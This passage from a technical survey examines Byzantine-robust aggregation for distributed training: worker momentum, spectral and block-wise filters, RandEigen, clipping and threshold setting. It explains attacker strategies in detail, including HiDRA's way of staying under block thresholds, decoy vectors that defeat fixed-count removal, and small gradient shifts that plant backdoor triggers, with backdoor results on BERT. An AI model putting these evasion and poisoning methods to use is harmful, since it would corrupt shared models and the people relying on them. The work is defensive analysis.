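known as worker momentum. If the parameters hardly move, β = 0.99 reduces the standard deviation of honest noise to 7 per cent of its original value. A constant deviation does not shrink, so it becomes easier to detect, and the server can lower its threshold in proportion to the honest variance. The steps have to be small, because the average includes gradients from earlier parameters.

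With worker momentum, the average squared gradient tends to zero. The number of rounds needed to reduce the gradient's length to γ is proportional to (1/m + ε)/γ⁴. Ignoring constants, corruption multiplies the number of rounds by 21 for the 200 workers. SafeguardSGD's factor is only 3, but it requires a limit on the length of the noise in honest workers' gradients, while worker momentum requires only that the noise have bounded variance.

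In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 25 workers corrupted, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, including under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Centred clipping, which limits how far any vector can move the result from the previous aggregate, gave the best results. Under that attack, it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* determines which part of the error floor remains. Without momentum, the average squared gradient has a floor of order

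κ·(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²),

where σ² now bounds the total noise variance of one worker, and G and B describe heterogeneity as before. Worker momentum removes σ² from this floor but leaves G². Matching lower bounds show that neither result can be improved by more than a constant factor for the corresponding algorithm. For the 200 workers and the smallest possible κ, the denominator reaches zero at B² = 8, as in the earlier breakdown example.

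Other changes to the optimizer have not removed the floor. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) combines momentum with steps of fixed length and still finds a bias floor proportional to κ. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) orthogonalizes the momentum. Adding extrapolation to this method improves the ordinary optimization error but leaves the error due to corruption unchanged.

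The protection from momentum also depends on the same workers staying corrupted. A worker's running average still contains its earlier corrupted gradients after it becomes honest again, so an adversary that moves between workers can contaminate many averages while controlling few workers at a time. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated this with three workers over 3,000 rounds. Training drifted towards worse solutions when the corrupted worker changed, and the drift grew with the strength of the attack.

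If the adversary can choose different workers in every round, the lower bound of *Learning from History* applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. The paper suggests registering participants in advance, which can stop a worker from returning under a new name. An adversary can still take over different registered machines.

### Filtering in blocks

Finding the direction of greatest variance takes a lot of memory and time in a large model. With a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The standard computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, so a million would take nearly five years.

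To reduce the computing time, Zhu and colleagues filtered blocks of 1,000 parameters separately. By the same estimate, 1,000 blocks take 150 seconds. But the adversary can then shift every block by as much as the filter admits. The blocks contain different parameters, so the shifts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up. If each of c blocks admits a shift of s, the total is s√c. With many workers, ε = 0.1 and k = √20, the admitted-shift formula gives 0.63σ per block. The total over 1,000 blocks is about 20σ, compared with 0.63σ for one filter on the entire gradient.

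The full factor of √c appears only if there are enough workers to estimate the covariance well. With 180 honest workers and normal noise, the honest limit that covers all 1,000 blocks at 99 per cent confidence is 13.8σ². The filter then admits 2.6σ per block and 82σ in total, compared with 53σ without blocks. Splitting increases the total by less than √c here because the filter for the entire gradient already has to allow for a large sampling error.

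A low effective rank also limits the loss from splitting. Suppose the server sets each block's threshold as a fixed multiple of the honest top eigenvalue in that block. The total squared shift is then at most proportional to the sum of these eigenvalues, which cannot exceed the trace of the honest sample covariance. That trace is r times the covariance's top eigenvalue, where r is the effective rank. Splitting therefore increases the admitted shift by a factor of at most about √r, or 2 for an effective rank of 4. A single threshold for all blocks does not guarantee this limit, because it must be high enough for the noisiest block and is therefore too high for the others.

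### What HiDRA demonstrated

Choudhary and colleagues showed with their HiDRA attack that block filters can fail badly in practice. The attack keeps the corruption in every block within the gap between the honest variance and the rejection threshold, so the filter removes none of it.

The tests used 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, with identically distributed data, and small convolutional networks for classifying images. The filter worked on blocks of 1,000 parameters with k = √20. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, first when the adversary knew all honest vectors and then when it knew only those of its own workers.

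| Dataset | Parameters | Loss, all vectors known | Loss, own vectors known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,700,000 | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94 to 7 per cent, worse than random guessing among ten classes. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting. The measured bias grew in proportion to √d, almost exactly as the theory predicted.

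The experiments don't show how much of the damage came from splitting the gradient into blocks. All blocks had the same variance limit, 10⁻⁵, which was looser than necessary for the less noisy ones, and no experiment filtered the entire gradient for comparison. With 80 honest workers and normal noise of equal variance in every direction, splitting these models' gradients into blocks would multiply the admitted shift by only about 1.4. Real gradient noise is less even, so the true factor could be quite different.

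### Whether the obstacle is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues argue that any aggregator with a dimension-independent bias factor faces the same computational obstacle. They construct a class of inputs with corrupted vectors along two perpendicular directions. For these inputs, one can compute the approximate direction of greatest variance from the aggregator's output with little extra work, so a fast aggregator would provide a fast way to find that direction.

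This proves that the aggregation problem is hard if finding the direction is hard, but they do not prove that finding the direction is hard. They say only that they know of no faster method for these inputs. They also acknowledge approximate methods that take order m²d time for m received vectors, which is far less than d³ when there are few workers.

With few workers, even the exact computation is practical. The covariance of m gradients has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to scaling, as the m × m matrix of inner products between the centred gradients. For 200 workers and a million parameters, computing these products takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, compared with 10¹⁸ for d³. For the largest model in the HiDRA tests, it takes fewer than 2 × 10¹⁰. The server needs to compute the products only once per round, because later passes of the filter change only the weights.

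Random projection is another way to use the small number of workers. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, multiply the gradients by a random matrix that reduces them to

18·(m + 2·log(2/p))/τ²

dimensions. Except with probability p, this changes the squared length of every weighted sum of the m gradients by a factor between 1 − τ and 1 + τ. For 200 workers, τ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, about 15,000 dimensions are enough, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion.

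Zuo and colleagues apply the projection to Krum and other distance-based rules. The projection also preserves the top eigenvalue to within the same factor, because that eigenvalue is proportional to the squared length of one such weighted sum. The adversary must not know the projection matrix in advance, or it could choose a shift that the projection hides.

The computation is a more serious problem when each of many training examples contributes its own gradient, because m²d is then large. But Choudhary and colleagues limit their conclusion to deterministic aggregators that work for all feasible distributions, and RandEigen, the randomized filter of Lee and colleagues, processes the entire gradient in nearly linear time. HiDRA therefore exposed a weakness in how servers ran spectral filters, not a limit on every possible filter.

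### Poisoning that hardly moves the mean

Some attacks do not need a large bias. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. On other inputs the model behaves almost normally, so a test of its overall accuracy may not reveal the backdoor.

Baruch and colleagues tested such a pattern on CIFAR-10 with 12 of 51 workers corrupted. They limited the shift in each parameter to 0.2 standard deviations.

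| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 59.6% | – |
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point under the three robust rules, while nearly all triggered images received the attacker's label. The plain average diluted the CIFAR-10 attack enough to resist it, but failed completely on MNIST when the attackers used a larger shift.

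A spectral filter would probably have missed shifts this small too. Even if the corrupted workers shifted all of a million parameters by the full 0.2σ, they would add only 7,200σ² to the variance along one direction. With 39 honest workers and normal noise of equal variance, the honest limit is about 26,100σ².

A covariance bound limits the length of the bias, but not its effect on a particular input. Suppose a linear model has one weight that matters only when the trigger is present. No honest example contains the trigger, so the honest gradients for this weight are always zero. If the 20 corrupted workers each report a slope of −0.1σ, the mean moves by 0.01σ and the variance for that weight is 0.0009σ², far below any threshold based on σ². Because nothing reverses this shift, the weight grows by 10σ after 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, while the model's answers to ordinary inputs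 do not change.

In this simple model, a server could notice the corruption by adding up each worker's gradients or by learning that the honest variance for this weight is zero. Both are harder in a neural network, where the trigger affects parameters that ordinary inputs also use. A worker can also compute its gradients as prescribed on data that contain planted examples. The server may then be unable to tell that worker from an honest one with unusual data. *Learning from History* treats backdoors separately from attacks on training and calls them an open challenge when workers hold different data.

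Many known backdoors are less subtle. Lee and colleagues show examples from image and language models in which the poisoned gradients are much larger than the clean ones, so a filter has a good chance of removing them. They explicitly leave open the possibility that some attacks barely bias any single step. A lower threshold would not stop such attacks, because the shift they need in each round can be smaller than the sampling error of the honest average. In the linear example, the shift is 0.01σ, while the honest average of an ordinary parameter typically varies by 0.07σ.

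## Setting the threshold when the honest variance is unknown

Every threshold so far is a multiple of the honest variance σ² or of an upper bound λ on the top eigenvalue of the honest sample covariance. A server rarely knows either, but it can measure the variance on trusted gradients, estimate it from the gradients it receives, or use a rule that limits removals and doesn't depend on the variance. The table compares these options for 200 workers and ε = 0.1.

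| Method | The server must know | Effect on a round without attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference sample | trusted gradients at the current parameters | almost none if the sample is fresh |
| Scale estimate from received gradients | ε and the shape of the noise | almost none |
| Su and Xu's stopping rule | ε | removes up to 31 workers |
| Fixed-count removal | ε | removes 20 workers |
| Adaptive clipping | ε | shortens the 36 longest vectors |
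| RandEigen | ε | can remove more than half of the workers |

### A clean reference sample

A server with a small dataset of its own can set the threshold by computing gradients on that data and multiplying the top eigenvalue of their covariance matrix by the filter's constant k. Lee and colleagues object that clean gradients are hard to obtain. Even with clean gradients, the threshold can be badly wrong, because the top eigenvalue depends on the number of gradients in the sample. For normal noise with variance σ² in every direction, the top eigenvalue is typically about σ²(1 + √(d/n))², where n is the number of gradients and d is their dimension.

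| Gradients in the sample | 20 parameters | A million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7σ² | 20,300σ² |
| 180 | 1.8σ² | 5,700σ² |
| 1,000 | 1.3σ² | 1,060σ² |

The filter has to accept 180 honest workers, so the middle row gives the right threshold. A sample of 50 makes the threshold 50 per cent too high with 20 parameters and 3.6 times as high as it should be with a million. A sample of 1,000 estimates the true covariance better but makes the threshold too low. With a million parameters and k = 2.25, the threshold would be about 2,400σ², which the 180 honest workers exceed in every round. The reference sample therefore needs about as many gradients as there are honest workers, each from a batch of the same size.

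That takes the server as much computation as all the honest workers together, so its operator may want to reuse an old measurement. In the linear regression example, the variance is 201 at distance 10 from the optimum and 51 at distance 5. With exact gradients and the step size in Su and Xu's theorem, training moves from distance 10 to distance 5 in a single round. A threshold that is one round old would be 3.9 times too high. With many workers and k = 2.25, this raises the largest undetected shift from 0.39 to 0.94 of the current standard deviation. Near the optimum the variance barely changes, so an old measurement does less harm.

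Gradients from a single dataset also don't include the offsets that arise between workers with different data. If the real workers' data differs, a threshold set from this reference sample is too low, and the filter rejects honest workers with unusual data.

### Estimating the scale from the received gradients

For one parameter, the server can estimate the noise from the workers' values despite the corruption. A common choice is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For normal noise, multiplying this deviation by 1.48 gives the standard deviation.

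With 20 of 200 values corrupted, the adversary can move this estimate only moderately. If it places its values far from the centre, the median distance becomes the 100th smallest of the 180 honest distances instead of the 90th. If it places them at the centre, the median distance becomes the 80th smallest. The estimated variance therefore lies between 24 per cent below and 29 per cent above σ², apart from sampling error and a small error in the centre.

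The factor 1.48 depends on the noise being normal. For two-sided exponential noise, the same formula gives only about half the true variance. If the noise is only assumed to have bounded variance, the estimate can be zero whatever σ² is, because the median distance is zero when honest workers usually send the true gradient and only occasionally make a large error.

In high dimensions, the trace is easy to estimate, unlike the top eigenvalue. If 20 of 200 workers are corrupted, 81 per cent of pairs consist of two honest workers, so the median squared distance over all pairs lies between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the squared distances between honest workers. With a million parameters and equal variance in every direction, those honest distances vary by only about 0.1 per cent, so half the median gives the trace almost exactly.

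The honest limit on the top eigenvalue also depends on the effective rank. For normal noise and 180 workers, the limit is about 48 per cent of the trace if the effective rank is 4, and 0.6 per cent if the rank is a million. An adversary can make the effective rank look small by adding a large variance in one direction, so the server cannot trust the effective rank it computes from the received gradients.

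### Su and Xu's stopping rule

Su and Xu need an alternative to σ because the honest variance in their setting depends on the unknown distance from the optimum. They keep their filter's scores and weights but replace the variance threshold with a limit on removals. Before each pass, the server counts how many vectors would remain after it. It carries out the pass only if that number is at least

α(2 + α)m/(4 − α), where α = 1 − ε.

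For 200 workers and ε = 0.1, the limit is 168.4, so at least 169 vectors always remain. The filter can discard up to 31 vectors even in a round without attackers, because it does not stop when the variance is low.

The proof compares this rule with the original one. While the variance exceeds the original threshold, honest vectors lose so little weight that at least 168.4 of them survive the next pass. If the next pass would leave fewer vectors, the variance must already have fallen below the threshold, and the original filter would have stopped at that point with a small bias. Any later passes remove a limited fraction of a set with bounded variance, so they can move its mean only a limited distance.

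The bias is still of order σ√ε, where σ² is the upper bound on the honest sample covariance. The constants in the proof roughly double, from about 72σ to 138σ for ε = 0.1, and both are much too large to be useful.

The same argument gives a better bound for the simpler weight-reducing filter. Suppose the server stops before the total weight removed exceeds 2ε. While the variance is above 2.25λ, honest vectors lose less weight than corrupted ones, whose total weight is only ε. The variance must therefore fall to 2.25λ before the server reaches its limit. The bias is then at most 0.64√λ, and removing up to another fifth of the weight can add √(2.25λ·0.2/0.8), or 0.75√λ. Without knowing λ, the server can thus guarantee a bias of at most 1.4√λ, a little over twice the guarantee with λ known, but it may discard a fifth of the total weight in every round.

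These rules are sensitive to the assumed ε. Suppose 20 workers are corrupted but the server assumes 10, which raises Su and Xu's limit to 183.8. If the 20 corrupted vectors are close together and far from the honest ones, they all receive the highest score, so the next pass would remove all of them and leave 180 vectors. Because 180 is below the limit, the server doesn't run that pass, and all 20 remain, however far away they are.

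### Removing a fixed number of vectors

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defence (2021) removes a preset number of vectors in each of several runs. In each run, the server selects a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction of greatest variance there, and scores every worker by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. It then discards the workers with the highest scores, and the number it discards is proportional to the number it believes are corrupted. After the last run, it averages the vectors of the workers that survived every run.

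In one dimension, this works well without any estimate of σ. With normal noise and one run that removes 20 values, the adversary can place its 20 values about 1.8σ from the honest mean without the server removing any of them. The server instead removes 20 honest values, about two thirds of them from the opposite side of the mean. The resulting bias is 0.26σ, between the shifts of 0.21σ and 0.35σ that variance thresholds of 1.3σ² and 2σ² allowed. In a round without attackers, removing the 20 values farthest from the mean raises the sampling error by about 14 per cent.

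With many parameters, decoys can defeat the method. Suppose 5 corrupted workers send +D and another 5 send −D along one direction. These decoys create a large variance without moving the mean. The other 10 corrupted workers send 0.9D along a perpendicular direction, where the variance is slightly lower. The server finds the decoys' direction and removes the 10 decoys along with 10 other workers, most or all of them honest. The remaining corrupted vectors then move the mean by about 0.05D, and the adversary can make D as large as it likes.

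Using random subsets of parameters does not prevent this if both directions are spread over all parameters, because each subset then contains nearly the same pattern. Lee and colleagues raise the same general objection, that the defence considers only corruption aligned with the top direction, and cite an analysis by Choudhary and colleagues. A standard spectral filter handles the decoys by recomputing the direction after each pass.

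### Adaptive clipping

Clipping shortens long vectors instead of removing them. A clipping level fixed in advance conflicts with (f, κ)-robustness, which limits the error in proportion to the honest spread. If all honest workers send the same vector g, the spread is zero and a robust rule must return exactly g. But if g is twice as long as the clipping level C, every honest vector becomes g/2. Any robust rule applied afterwards returns g/2, so the error is C, while the bound is zero for every finite κ.

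Allouah and colleagues, who introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, proposed an adaptive clipping threshold in 2025. The server sorts the vectors by length and shortens the longest 2f(m − f)/m of them, rounded down, to the length of the next longest. With f = 20 corrupted workers out of m = 200, it shortens 36 vectors to the length of the 37th. If all honest vectors are identical, the 37th has their common length however long the corrupted ones are, so clipping leaves the honest vectors unchanged.

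When honest vectors differ, clipping can still bias their mean. If it shortens a fraction a of them by an average length of E, their mean moves by at most aE. The honest lengths then have a variance of at least a(1 − a)E², and the spread of the vectors is at least as large, so the squared movement is at most a/(1 − a) times the spread. Here a is at most 36/180, so this factor is at most 0.25. Allouah and colleagues' theorem adds the same amount, 2f/(m − 2f), to the κ of the rule that follows. The smallest possible κ for the 200 workers therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.375, which makes the bias limit 1.7 times as large.

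Adaptive clipping ensures that no vector is longer than the longest honest one, but it replaces only the cut-off on length. Twenty corrupted vectors of ordinary honest length can still shift a plain average by 100σ in the million-parameter model, so the server needs a robust aggregation rule after clipping.

### How RandEigen works

RandEigen is a spectral filter for the entire gradient that uses no variance threshold. It stops when the top eigenvalue no longer changes between passes, on the reasoning that the eigenvalue should settle near its honest value once the harmful vectors are gone. It proceeds as follows:

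1. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it from d entries to log(d)/0.1². For a million parameters, this is about 1,380.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which magnifies its component along the top direction more than any other. RandEigen uses about 41 multiplications here.
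3. Stop if the top eigenvalue differs from that of the previous pass by at most one part in 100,000.
4. Stop if at most (1 − 5ε)m vectors remain, or after 2εm passes.
5. Otherwise, remove each vector with probability equal to its distance from the mean along this direction, divided by the largest such distance. Return to step 2.

The server then averages the remaining workers' original gradients. With the random projection, the total computing time is on the order of md·log d, nearly proportional to the size of the input.

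With few workers, calculating the top eigenvalue exactly is faster than using a projection. Projecting 200 gradients with a million parameters each to roughly 1,400 dimensions takes about 2.8 × 10¹¹ multiplications, whereas computing the matrix of their inner products takes 4 × 10¹⁰ and gives the exact top eigenvalue. The projection saves time only when there are more vectors than projected dimensions, as there can be when each training example contributes a gradient.

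The stopping test also requires more precision than the method guarantees. Lee and colleagues choose the number of power iterations for an accuracy of 10 per cent, but step 3 tests for changes of 0.001 per cent. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen as its aggregator, describes the stopping rule as an "equivalent heuristic".

### Problems with the RandEigen guarantee

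For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues' theorem limits the expected bias to β√λ, with

β = √20·(2/ε + 2).

This is called near-optimal because β is a constant for any fixed ε. But β grows as corruption becomes rarer, even though the problem should get easier.

| Corrupted fraction | RandEigen's β | Standard filter with k = √20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 903 | 0.24 |

With 200 workers, the bound gives very little information. If the covariance of n honest gradients has top eigenvalue λ, each gradient lies within √(nλ) of their mean, a distance of about 13.6√λ for 184 honest workers. This limit on every honest gradient is much tighter than the theorem's limit on the aggregate. At ε = 1/12, the theorem's limit is tighter only with more than about 13,500 honest workers.

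The large constant comes partly from step 5, which uses distances where the standard filter uses squared distances. Deviations from the overall mean sum to zero, so the honest and corrupted groups have equal and opposite totals. When the corrupted vectors all sit at one point, the honest distances therefore add up to at least as much as the corrupted ones, so the filter removes at least as many honest workers as corrupted ones on average. In the earlier one-parameter example, with 20 corrupted values at 10σ, one pass removes all 20 and about 23 honest workers. With squared distances, it removed the equivalent of four or five honest workers. The proof avoids this problem only when the mean has moved farther than any gradient it counts as an inlier, and it allows inliers to be very far out.

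A more serious problem is that the eigenvalue can stay the same while the bias is large. Suppose 184 of 200 workers are honest and all send zero. Of the 16 corrupted workers, four send +D and four send −D along one axis, which gives a variance of 0.04D². The other eight send E along a second axis, with E² = (23.04/23)·D². The variance along the second axis is slightly lower, at 0.0385D², so the first pass removes exactly the eight vectors on the first axis. The other eight corrupted vectors are now 8 of 192, so the variance along their axis rises to (1/24)(23/24)E² = 0.04D². The eigenvalue has not changed, so the filter stops with a bias of about D/24.

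The honest variance in this example is zero, so the theorem should guarantee zero bias. The example contradicts the theorem for the version of the algorithm without random projection. Lee and colleagues derive RandEigen's guarantee from that result. Their proof relies on a lemma that the eigenvalue must fall on average whenever the bias is large, but one step in deriving the lemma wrongly omits the numbers of vectors from a subtraction. The full algorithm would usually escape this attack because a secret projection changes the two variances by unpredictable amounts, but the proof does not include this protection.

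The filter can also stop too late in rounds without attackers. With one parameter and 200 honest workers whose noise is normal, each pass removes about 27 per cent of the remaining workers. The first pass lowers the variance by 37 per cent, far too much for the variance to count as settled. With ε = 0.1, removal continues until no more than 100 workers remain and usually ends with about 75. If parameters far outnumber workers, the top eigenvalue rises as the filter removes honest workers, and roughly doubles when half are gone.

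### How RandEigen performed in tests

Lee and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They trained small image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters for 100 steps, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and averaged the results over five trials. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to recognize sentiment, with 20 clients and 20 steps. The figures in the table are test accuracies, and the block-wise filter worked on blocks of 1,000 parameters.

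| Task | Attack | RandEigen | Block-wise filter | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | HiDRA | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HiDRA | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | none | 92.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | HiDRA | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

A second block-wise method did no better under HiDRA, with 10.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Against attacks not designed for spectral filters, RandEigen and the block-wise filters performed about equally well. One such attack reduced the plain average's accuracy on MNIST to 14.7 per cent, while both kinds of filter kept it at 94 per cent. A backdoor attack on BERT succeeded on every triggered input without a defence. It succeeded on 9.1 per cent of them with the block-wise filter and 6.6 per cent with RandEigen.

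Lee and colleagues attribute the result under HiDRA to processing the entire gradient and to avoiding a sharp threshold. The tests do not separate these explanations, because none included a filter that applies a known threshold to the entire gradient. HiDRA was also designed to evade thresholds applied to blocks of the gradient. No test used an attack designed against RandEigen's own stopping rule, such as one with decoys.

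The main tests used ε = 0.2, well above the theorem's limit of 1/12. At that value, the minimum number of remaining vectors, (1 − 5ε)m, is zero. As written, the algorithm would keep removing honest gradients for up to 40 passes and soon have none left, so the tested program presumably stopped earlier. Two tests with centralized training used ε below 0.05, and in these RandEigen reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 87 to 4.2 per cent and from 93 to 3.1 per cent.

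On the image tasks, aggregation took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per step with RandEigen and 32 to 42 seconds with the block-wise filters. For inputs with about 9,000 dimensions and no division into blocks, RandEigen was more than 300 times as fast. The BERT timings are less reliable because three of the times for the block-wise methods match the MNIST times to a hundredth of a second, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters.

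### Checking a deployed threshold

Good accuracy in a test without attackers does not show that a threshold is right. A server that kept only 75 of 200 honest workers at random would increase its sampling error by 63 per cent, but this might hardly affect accuracy on an easy task such as MNIST. An evaluation of a deployed filter should therefore examine which workers it keeps as well as how the finished model performs.

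An operator can measure the honest rejection rate by running the system with only trusted workers and counting the rounds in which the top eigenvalue exceeds the honest limit λ. At 99 per cent confidence, this should happen in about 10 of 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 30 would mean that the limit is too low. If the filter rejects different workers each time, the noise is larger or heavier-tailed than the bound assumes. Repeated rejection of the same workers points to unusual data. With fixed-count removal, the total number of rejections is always the same, so only their distribution across workers is informative. For example, if the server removes 20 of 200 workers per round, a typical worker should be removed about 10 times in 100 rounds, and one removed 60 times probably holds different data.

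The server should track the top eigenvalue over time, recording it before filtering along with its eigenvector, the batch size and the number of workers that reported.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily while the threshold stays fixed | the honest noise has shrunk and the threshold is now too loose |
| Rises when fewer workers report | parameters outnumber workers, so the sample overstates the variance |
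| Does not fall when batches grow | the spread comes from different data or an attack, not sampling noise |
| Keeps the same direction for many rounds | a persistent group, either an honest minority or attackers |
| Stays just below the threshold round after round | an adversary may know the threshold |

Running the filter on the same stored gradients with ε halved and doubled shows how sensitive the aggregate is to ε. The smallest safe multiple of λ rises only from 2.11 at ε = 0.05 to 2.67 at ε = 0.2, so a threshold based on λ should give similar aggregates. If they differ a lot, a large group of gradients probably lies near the threshold. Rules that count removals depend much more on ε. If their aggregate changes sharply when ε rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the smaller value may have left a distant group in place. If it changes gradually while the number of rejected workers keeps growing, the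 larger value is probably removing ordinary honest gradients.

The last check is to calculate the bound's failure probability for the actual number of workers. Data and Diggavi's theorem guarantees success in only 11 per cent of rounds for 200 workers. RandEigen's proof gives a failure probability of the form exp(−c·mε), where the constant c is unspecified. For 200 workers and ε = 1/12, this is 6 in 100 million if c = 1, but 35 per cent if c = 1/16. If the failure probability is large or depends on an unknown constant, the bound cannot justify a threshold for that number of workers.

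Simulated honest rounds can only partly replace such a bound. If 1,000 of them produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows up to about 30 failures in 10,000 training rounds.
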